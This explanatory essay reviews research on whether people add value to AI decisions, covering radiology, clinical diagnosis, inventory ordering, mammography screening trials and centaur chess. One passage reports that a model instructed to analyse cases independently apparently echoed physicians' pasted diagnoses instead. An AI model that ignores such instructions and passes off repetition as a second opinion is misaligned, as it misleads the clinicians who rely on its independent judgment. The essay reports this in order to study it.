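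The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity and abnormalities around the heart. The measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction with a radiologist's independent one scored 0.88, which reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs by a fifth, from 15% to 12%. The radiologists' judgments clearly had the potential to add value, even though the AI outperformed most of them.

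The radiologists didn't realise how the AI's predictions and the clinical history affected their work. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did bring their estimates closer to the right answer, by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. AI predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

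### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace these losses to two mistakes. They model a radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction as

log odds with AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds without AI),

where the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how strongly its prediction favours the condition being present. Someone who uses both sources perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. In the model that fits the data best, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found it too.

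The second mistake people make is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The AI's assessment is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, and the radiologist has already noticed much of the evidence behind it.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one of them a probability of 40%. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a factor of six. Now suppose the radiologist had already reached 50% because of the same shadow that raised the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate from that shadow is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably stay at 50% or come down a little. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as new and gives it full weight goes up to 86%. With the estimated weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and ends at 61%, which is still a move in the wrong direction.

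In this example, distrusting the AI limits the damage from double counting. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would never do worse with the AI than without it. Advice can make someone's decisions worse only if they double count or give the AI too much weight.

To test this explanation, the researchers sorted readings by how double counting would affect the AI's evidence. The average error, measured as the gap between the stated probability and the right answer, was 0.22.

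| If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent, it points | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change for an ideal user of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too strongly | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

When the rows are weighted by their shares, the actual change is almost exactly zero. An ideal user would have reduced the error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. The ideal column depends on a statistical model and may be somewhat inaccurate, but the gap between the columns is large.

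About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate on average with AI than without. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at 15 findings from the same experiment and found a small overall gain in accuracy, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, by about half a point for each standard deviation. This is only an association, and it is weaker in some versions of the analysis, but it makes sense because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

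### Too little trust and too much

Overreliance can't explain why teams do worse than a stronger AI, although critics of human oversight often blame it. Accepting AI answers without checking them can be dangerous, but a person who accepts every answer scores exactly what the AI scores, so their realised added value is zero. The −0.54 in Vaccaro and colleagues' data is instead evidence that harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones, as they did in the clinical datasets where the AI was stronger.

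When people rely too heavily on AI advice, they fail to correct the errors they were involved to catch. This does the most harm where they would have done better alone.

Trust can also change a lot over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all.

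Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would be good news. They may also have stopped looking as carefully, especially since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists still catch the AI's mistakes.

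### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that became a standard example of people with AI doing worse than the AI alone. Access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and physicians who used the model scored significantly lower than it did by itself. The median score was 74% for physicians with only conventional resources and 92% for the model alone.

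*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial by some of the same researchers, which tested a different way of working with AI. Seventy physicians worked on the same written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The model made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

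| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's assessment | 82% |
| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians improved by 7 to 10 points, and neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. This is a much better result than in 2024, although the change in instructions may not be the whole reason. About a third of the participants in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

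Both groups of physicians scored slightly below the AI alone, so their measured added value was slightly negative. But the AI's score came from only 30 graded answers, too few to rule out a real difference of several points in either direction.

The physicians' answers also appeared to influence the AI's in this trial. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the same message as the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model hadn't seen a physician's answers. A physician may take the AI's list for a second opinion when much of it repeats their own. A simple remedy is to get the AI's assessment before showing it anyone else's.

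*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a setting closer to a real appointment. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In about half of them, a separate AI listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in an estimated 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, so the benefit over ordinary practice is probably smaller. The author affiliations listed on the paper include the company that makes the tool.

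Again, the assisted doctors did about as well as the AI alone, but the comparison was very imprecise. The doctors' odds of being right could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

In the study, when the AI's main suggestion was wrong and the doctor could see it, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations. The researchers also ran the AI in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 40% of the time even though they never saw it. So most of the agreement seems to come from the doctor and the AI making the same mistake on the same evidence. Without the unassisted group, the researchers could easily have attributed all of the agreement to doctors seeing the AI's suggestion. The remaining 17 points may reflect overreliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

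These two trials don't settle the matter for language models in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the available studies and found that clinicians with AI "did not universally outperform AI-only". The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and highly dependent on context.

### A stock-ordering game that teams won

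Human-AI teams sometimes outperform the AI alone, even when the AI is better than the humans. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a game ordering stock for a clothing retailer. In each period they chose how much to order, saw how much customers bought, and earned the profit on sales minus the cost of holding leftover stock. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock ever left over.

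| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

The language model narrowly outscored people who saw only the algorithm's recommendation. When people also saw the model's recommendation, they scored about 11% higher than the model alone and 15% higher than people without it. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment had no true "human alone" baseline, since everyone saw the algorithm's recommendation. Realised added value depends on the comparison with the language model, so the missing baseline doesn't affect it.

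Participants improved on the model by noticing things it had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived. The algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit, and the model sometimes failed to account for the loss, so participants ordered more than it recommended. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could also reason this way, which is why it beat the algorithm, but its mistakes didn't coincide with the participants' mistakes.

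Several features of the game favoured the team. The people were nearly as good as the model, and they saw the results of their decisions every period, feedback that most of the earlier experiments lacked. How the two worked together also mattered. When people could only give occasional guidance, they did not help, and the team scored slightly below the model alone.

Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model could have done alone. That estimate deserves some scepticism because nobody played the same game both ways, so it relies on comparing the spread of scores between groups. It also compares each participant's single score with the model's *average* score over many runs. Since the model's recommendations vary from run to run, a participant who copied every one would beat its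 average about half the time through luck alone. The 11% gain in average score over the model doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only three products and one group of participants, and the team's advantage was much clearer for one product than for the other two.

### If people can't learn to use the advice

A defender of the inference could accept all of this and still object that potential added value doesn't matter. A hospital treats patients with the doctors and procedures it has, and information that never improves a decision doesn't help those patients. If decisions are less accurate than the AI's own whenever doctors have the final say, and nobody can teach the doctors to do otherwise, then their realised added value, which is what matters, is negative.

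This is a serious argument, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment supports it better than most. The radiologists received written instructions and a video, studied 50 example cases with the AI's predictions, and passed a comprehension test. About 60% had worked with AI tools before, and only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. If all this wasn't enough for them to use the AI's advice well, a hospital shouldn't assume that a training day will be. If an AI is clearly better alone and a fair trial shows that giving doctors the final say makes decisions less accurate, the hospital has a good reason to take the final say away, at least as far as accuracy is concerned.

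It is still unclear whether people can be taught to use AI advice well, because few experiments have given them both practice and feedback. Between 2024 and 2025, doctors using AI on the same cases went from doing significantly worse than the AI alone to roughly matching it. By then the model had different instructions and the doctors had more experience with such tools. This shows that the losses can shrink, but not that doctors can reliably improve on an AI that outperforms them.

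A person can also contribute without using the AI's advice, contrary to the objection's assumption. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the combination that scored 0.88 used predictions radiologists made without seeing the AI's. The radiologists were poor at weighing the AI's evidence against their own, but a simple statistical formula could do it for them.

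## Combining judgments by rule and dividing cases between people and AI

People who see an AI's advice before deciding have to judge how much of it is new to them and when to trust it, and they often do this badly. Two other arrangements remove the need for that judgment. In one, the person and the AI answer independently and a rule combines their answers. In the other, a rule assigns each case to either the AI or people.

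### A formula for unequal partners

Much of the work on combining answers builds on a model that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues published in 2022 in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. People and image-recognition networks labelled the same distorted photographs, and each label came with a confidence score. The model uses past cases to estimate how confidence relates to accuracy for people and for networks, and how strongly their confidence scores are correlated. It then calculates the most probable label for a new photograph.

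Steyvers and colleagues found that the less accurate of two sources can still improve the combined answer if the gap in accuracy is small enough. How small it must be depends on the correlation between the sources.

Their photographs had only a short list of possible labels. Doctors can choose from tens of thousands of diagnoses and may describe the same one in different words, so answers that mean the same thing have to be matched before a formula can combine them.

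### Merging doctors' and models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, solved this matching problem for 2,133 short written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to them. Five language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, read the same cases and each listed the five most probable diagnoses. The answers were then merged as follows:

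1. Software standardises spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looks for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that groups synonyms. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'.
2. For the rest, the software picks the entry closest in meaning. When the researchers tried this step on diagnoses that already had an exact match, it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time.
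3. Each diagnosis earns points equal to the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank on that source's list.
4. The software adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses by their totals.

The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A correct answer raised a member's weight, and raised it more when other members were wrong. In a team of two, if answers count only as right or wrong, a case changes the weights only when exactly one member is right. The weights therefore reflect what a member adds to the team as well as its accuracy. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

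A less accurate physician can help a model make a diagnosis. Suppose the model has a weight of 1.5 and the physician a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician ranks the clot first. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points, all from the model. The clot gets 0.75 from the model for second place and 1 from the physician, so it wins with 1.75. The ranked lists help because they show when the model's first choice has a close rival. If each had named only one diagnosis, the model would have won every disagreement and the physician would have added nothing.

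### What one physician adds to one model

Zöller and colleagues found that adding one physician improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

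The physicians could help because they knew some of the answers that the models missed. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and groups of five listed it 55% to 65% of the time. There are too many possible diagnoses for lucky guesses to explain this.

When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely than two models to have ranked the same wrong diagnosis first. Points therefore tended to accumulate on the right diagnosis and scatter across the wrong ones.

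Some of the reported improvement is less useful than it sounds, because one of the measures counts a team as right if the correct diagnosis is anywhere in its top five. A merged list can do well on this measure by covering more possibilities, but someone still has to choose among them. The physicians could also give a single diagnosis, while the models had to give five, so the physicians may be better than they look on that measure. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect, because the platform's editors chose the cases partly for their educational value.

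The study didn't include the cost of the physicians' time. If a physician is going to diagnose the patient anyway, merging in a model's list costs almost nothing. But a hospital that kept a physician only to supply a second list would have to pay for a full diagnosis of every case. The gain from adding a physician's list was also smallest with the best model. The study is good evidence that a less accurate physician can add value, but today's models are much stronger than those from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how much a physician adds now.

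In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam and colleagues gave language models physicians' input on complex cases and found that it improved the models' diagnoses. Pooled input from several clinicians helped the models rank the possibilities. But a model that receives advice may simply repeat it, as the model in Everett and colleagues' trial often did. A formula that merges independent lists of diagnoses avoids this problem.

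### A second person to break ties

Learning weights requires past cases with known outcomes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that needs no such cases, called the hybrid confirmation tree. As in the arrangement that Cabitza and colleagues studied, a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. Neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own.

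The researchers simulated the rule on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared its decisions with those people had made after seeing the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The improvement came from following the AI more often. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in most of them. The first two rows below give the researchers' estimates of how often each arrangement reached the right answer when the two disagreed. The last row and the last column are calculated from those estimates.

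| How the team settles a disagreement | When the AI is right (21% of all cases) | When the AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | Disagreements settled correctly, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person decides, having seen the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 21% |
| The team always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 21% |

The tree clearly beats advice, but on average it did about as well as the AI alone. Results differed widely between tasks. In the deception task, the AI was right about 87% of hotel reviews and people about 51%. If errors were independent, the tree would be right about 69% of the time, because two of its three possible votes belong to people who are almost guessing. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper, also identifies combinations of human and AI accuracy for which the tree does worse than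 the AI alone. The tree does better when people are about as good as the AI, as they are in several of the datasets.

The tree also needs more human time than advice does. A second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the most skilled people, who would then see only the contested cases. For the least accurate third of participants, accuracy was 17 points higher with a highly accurate tiebreaker than with AI advice. Breaking ties could therefore be a good use of a senior doctor's time. But most of the AIs were image classifiers and text models from before 2024, and one was ChatGPT 3.5, which was right on only 52% of news headlines. With a much better AI, the same rule would often replace right answers with wrong ones.

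### Learning when to defer

Instead of collecting two answers to every case, a team can send each case to whichever source is more likely to get it right. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Write *pA* for the AI's chance of being right on a particular case, *pH* for the human's chance, and *c* for the cost of the human's time, measured in the same units as the value of a right answer. The best rule hands the case to the human if

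*pH* − *pA* > *c*.

The head-to-head scores are averages of *pA* and *pH*, so they don't show how often the inequality holds. In the earlier example, giving a less accurate human the cases where the AI was unsure raised accuracy from the AI's 90% to 93%.

To learn the rule, a team needs past cases with the AI's answer, the human's independent answer and the right answer. It then fits one model to predict when the AI will be right and another to predict when the human will be. A more ambitious method trains the AI and the rule together, so that training focuses on the cases the AI will keep. This AI may score lower alone than one trained in the ordinary way, because it doesn't need to be good at the cases people will handle. The ordinary AI would then win a head-to-head comparison even though it works less well with people.

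The smaller the gap in accuracy between the human and the AI, the more past cases are needed to detect it. In the 93% example, the human was right on 75% of the unsure cases and the AI on 60%. If their errors are independent, about 76 unsure cases are enough for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. If the human were right on only 63%, it would take about 2,100 unsure cases, or roughly 10,500 cases in total, since the AI was unsure on a fifth of them. The team might also need separate records for each doctor, because doctors differ in which cases they find hard.

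A simpler rule gives people the cases where the AI is uncertain, without estimating how well people do. It needs much less data, but it assumes that people do better than the AI on those cases, which may be false.

Both kinds of rule can fail when the cases change. Suppose a hospital in the 93% example buys a new scanner, and its images make up a fifth of the cases on which the AI reports being sure. If the AI is right on only 60% of these images but still reports being sure, the team's accuracy falls to

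0.64 × 97.5% + 0.16 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%.

A human who was still right on 75% of the new images could raise this to about 89%, but the rule never sends the human those images. A change can also make the AI unsure about so many cases that the staff can't keep up.

The hospital may not notice, because people no longer judge the cases the AI keeps. It could send a small random share of those cases to people anyway and compare the answers with what turns out to be true. This takes some of the time that deferral was meant to save, but without it the hospital can't tell whether the rule still works.

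### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three forms:

- **AI first:** the AI does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
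- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could combine the work of doctors and AI in different ways at different times. In one example, a trauma centre has AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but lets the doctor go first when the centre is teaching trainees.

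Only case allocation removes people from some decisions entirely. In the AI-first form, the radiologist still depends on the AI's work, and a summary that omits an old cancer diagnosis can mislead the radiologist as much as a wrong reading of the scan. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol acknowledge AI must get much better at handling context before hospitals can use this form widely.

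The editorial calls for pilot programmes but doesn't test its proposal. Its strongest argument is that radiologists who decide with AI advice have a poor record. This is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't show which cases AI can safely handle alone. Researchers have studied that question most in breast screening.

### Routing mammograms by the AI's confidence

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer. Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether an AI could take over the cases it was confident about. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which used 41,469 exams from 2003 to 2018. The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

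For each exam, the AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. When its uncertainty was low, the AI cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests without a radiologist reading the exam. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The separate measure matters because neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes the probability alone a poor guide to certainty.

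The AI was certain on 38% of exams. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled almost the same share of women. Among the exams it decided alone, the AI missed only one cancer that screening had found, and one of the two radiologists had also rated that mammogram as normal.

The researchers, quoted by the healthcare news outlet AJMC, described the AI alone as less accurate than a single radiologist. The study is therefore an example of the reverse case, in which the AI loses the head-to-head comparison but still adds value. A hospital that kept only the winner would have rejected this AI, yet the AI could do 38% of the work without lowering the detection rate.

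The result clearly favours saving radiologists' reading time, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the study replayed old exams, so radiologists never worked through a stream of cases from which the AI had removed the clear ones. Their readings might change if nearly every case they saw was difficult. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions alone, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

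Another retrospective study used cases from the German screening programme to compare an AI alone, radiologists alone and a combination in which the AI cleared normal exams and helped with the rest. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the AI alone caught fewer cancers than the average radiologist (84.6% against about 87%), but here too the combination improved screening performance.

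### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on how AI affects screening in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a commercial system rated each exam's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

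Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds because the last screening missed them or they were not yet detectable.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
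|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%. The higher share of cancers caught is statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI-supported group needed 44% less screen reading and that screening found 29% more cancers. The gain in detection therefore did not require more reading time.

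However, a radiologist read every exam in both groups. MASAI shows that a screening programme can do without the second radiologist for most exams with AI's help. It doesn't show what the remaining radiologist added, because AI alone read the exams in neither group. The trial therefore doesn't support either the view that AI should replace radiologists or the view that radiologists are essential.

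The trial also can't show whether its AI was stronger than a radiologist. Other comparisons have had mixed results. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI scored higher than radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists read a selected set of exams for research, but that the two performed about equally when researchers used the readings radiologists had made during real screening.

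### Screening exams that no radiologist reads

A trial in Spain went further than MASAI by letting AI clear low-risk exams without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. All 31,301 women also had the standard reading by two radiologists, according to a summary on Cancer.fr. The standard reading could therefore reveal cancers in exams that the AI had cleared.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found more cancers. This suggests that radiologists add little on the exams an AI considers safest. But the AI could still have missed cancers that radiologists would have caught among the exams it cleared, because extra cancers found with its help among the other exams could outnumber those misses.

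*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that retrospectively applied a commercial AI to 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only the high-risk exams to radiologists could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. That 2.7% is an estimate of what radiologists contribute on low-risk exams.

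Whether those cancers justify the reading time depends on how many hours it takes to find each one. Suppose screening finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams, as in the Dutch study, and each reading takes 59 seconds, an average for routine mammograms. Two radiologists would then spend about 130 hours reading low-risk exams for each cancer they found among them. Three-dimensional exams probably take longer to read, so the real figure may be higher.

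Radiologists can achieve much more with their time elsewhere. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a workflow in which an AI flagged 1,345 exams for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. At 59 seconds per exam, the reviews took about 22 hours, or two hours for each extra cancer found. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

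The reviewers contributed a great deal here. If the programme had recalled every woman the AI flagged, 1,334 women without cancer would have had further tests, compared with 44 after human review. More than half of the dismissals came after reviewers looked at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI hadn't considered. A stricter threshold would have cut the flags to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers, but nearly all of those flags would also have been false alarms. Reviewers may soon lose the advantage of seeing earlier mammograms, since developers could give them to the AI too.

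Human time can also be worth paying for when it reduces spending on further tests. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models three options: two radiologists, an AI with a radiologist, and an AI alone. The AI alone might detect more cancers, but it would cost more and place greater demands on later care. The AI with a radiologist best balanced benefit and cost. These are projections rather than trial results, but they show how a screening programme could save a radiologist's salary and still cost more overall.

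## How the human contribution changes as the AI improves

People may be able to correct an AI's mistakes today, but the next version might not make them. So the conclusion that humans add nothing to an AI that outperforms them could be false now and become true later. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen in a simple mathematical model. Chess and hurricane forecasting have long records of what has happened in practice.

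### A shared pool of evidence

In the model, a person and an AI estimate the same number from a large pool of clues. Every clue is equally informative and has an independent error. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and they may share a few. Each averages its clues, so more clues mean a better estimate, and a more capable AI is one with more clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has.

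The person sees the AI's estimate and then makes the final decision. Amin and colleagues prove that

gain over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misuse.

The first term is what an ideal user would gain from the AI's estimate, and the penalty is how far the actual person falls short of that gain. The misuse in the model is double counting, which Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. The person knows exactly how accurate the AI is but treats all its evidence as new.

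Suppose the person and the AI have the same number of clues, and what everyone knows in advance is as informative as either set. Each has a squared error of 0.50 alone. If the overlap is 60%, the AI's new information lowers the error by 0.056 and double counting raises it by 0.022, so the team's error is 0.47. If the overlap is 80%, the new information lowers the error by only 0.026 and double counting raises it by 0.037, so the team's error is 0.51, slightly worse than either alone.

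The table shows which arrangement is best as the AI improves. Each number is the AI's clue count divided by the person's, so the AI wins the head-to-head comparison whenever the number is above 1.

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (low) | Never | Up to 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% (middling) | Up to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% (high) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

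With low overlap, even a weak AI helps. With middling overlap, a weak AI does harm at first, because it offers too little new information to make up for the double counting. With high overlap, the team is never the best choice.

How far ahead the AI must be before removing the person improves the results therefore depends on how much their clues overlap. At 80% overlap, removing the person is right as soon as the AI pulls ahead, at least if the only alternative is to let the person decide with the AI's advice. At 40% overlap, removing the person improves the results only once the AI has more than 1.7 times as many clues as the person.

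### Is automation inevitable?

In all three rows, the AI alone eventually wins. Amin and colleagues call this "inevitable" as AI improves, but the result depends on several assumptions.

The model's most important assumption is that people never get better at using the AI. An ideal user would do at least as well as the AI alone, no matter how capable it became, so the model favors automation only because people misuse the AI. The model also gives the person the final say and doesn't consider combining independent estimates with a formula, which could avoid much of the double counting.

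To overtake the team, the AI alone must also have more than half of the person's clues, which follows from rearranging the condition in Amin and colleagues' proof. Automation therefore isn't inevitable if more than half of what a doctor knows about a patient never reaches the AI, because even a doctor who double counts will then improve on the AI, however many other clues it gathers.

The overlap doesn't change as the AI improves, because the AI draws new clues at random from a fixed pool. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a new sensor or type of data would change the overlap, as would a change in what people pay attention to.

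Even if the person keeps some private information, its value shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose the person's private clues are half as informative as what everyone knows in advance, and an ideal user combines them with the AI's clues. Adding the person's clues to the AI's cuts squared error by 20% when the AI's clues are as informative as that common knowledge, but by only 5% when they are nine times as informative. A large gap in accuracy limits the benefit of averaging in a similar way.

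The model may underestimate what people contribute because it treats all evidence as many small clues. A doctor who learns that a patient stopped taking a medicine last week may have a single fact that settles the diagnosis. But the model may also underestimate the harm people do. It assumes that people give a strong AI the right weight, while the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI far too little. Someone who kept underweighting the AI would lose more accuracy as it improved.

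### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which people and computers play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, the first such match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998, between Kasparov and Veselin Topalov. Both players had a computer, so the match couldn't show whether either of them played better with a computer than a computer would alone.

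The best evidence comes from "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any programs they liked. Eight large ones took place between 2005 and 2008. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves.

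If the two groups had been equally good, each would have produced about half of the top performances. Freestyle players had 8 of the top 10 and 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often moves matched Stockfish's choice. They had slightly less than half when performances were ranked by the average size of errors. When Regan added computer games from the next five years, the freestyle players kept their lead in matching moves and were roughly level on errors.

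So human-computer teams were still competitive about a decade after Deep Blue's win, but this is weak evidence that the people added anything. The two groups played in different events, often with different time limits, and Regan's comparison doesn't test how a team's own programs would have played without the human. A team may have done well because it ran several good programs on fast hardware. Matching Stockfish's moves is also an imperfect measure of playing well, which may be why the measures disagree.

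The economist Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the human in these teams mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. The human's job was usually to combine the programs' recommendations in this way, not to find better moves.

It isn't clear exactly when adding a person to a computer stopped helping. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Cowen considered a competent person with a computer stronger than a computer alone, but thought a turning point might be near. In 2024, Cowen wrote that programs had "for years" been too strong for a person to help. These are an informed observer's judgments rather than measurements, so they only place the change somewhere between 2013 and 2024.

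Correspondence chess, in which players may have days to consider a move, doesn't settle the question either. The International Correspondence Chess Federation doesn't forbid computers, although Regan notes that even finalists consider using them a grey area. If both players use strong programs, the result can show who used them better, but not whether either player did better than a program would have done alone.

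The human contribution could also be real but too small to detect. Programs draw more often as they approach perfect play, which leaves little room for anyone to do better. Suppose a human and a program played as a team against the same program alone, and won 6% of games, lost 4% and drew the rest. Detecting that advantage reliably would take about 2,000 games, which few people would be willing to play.

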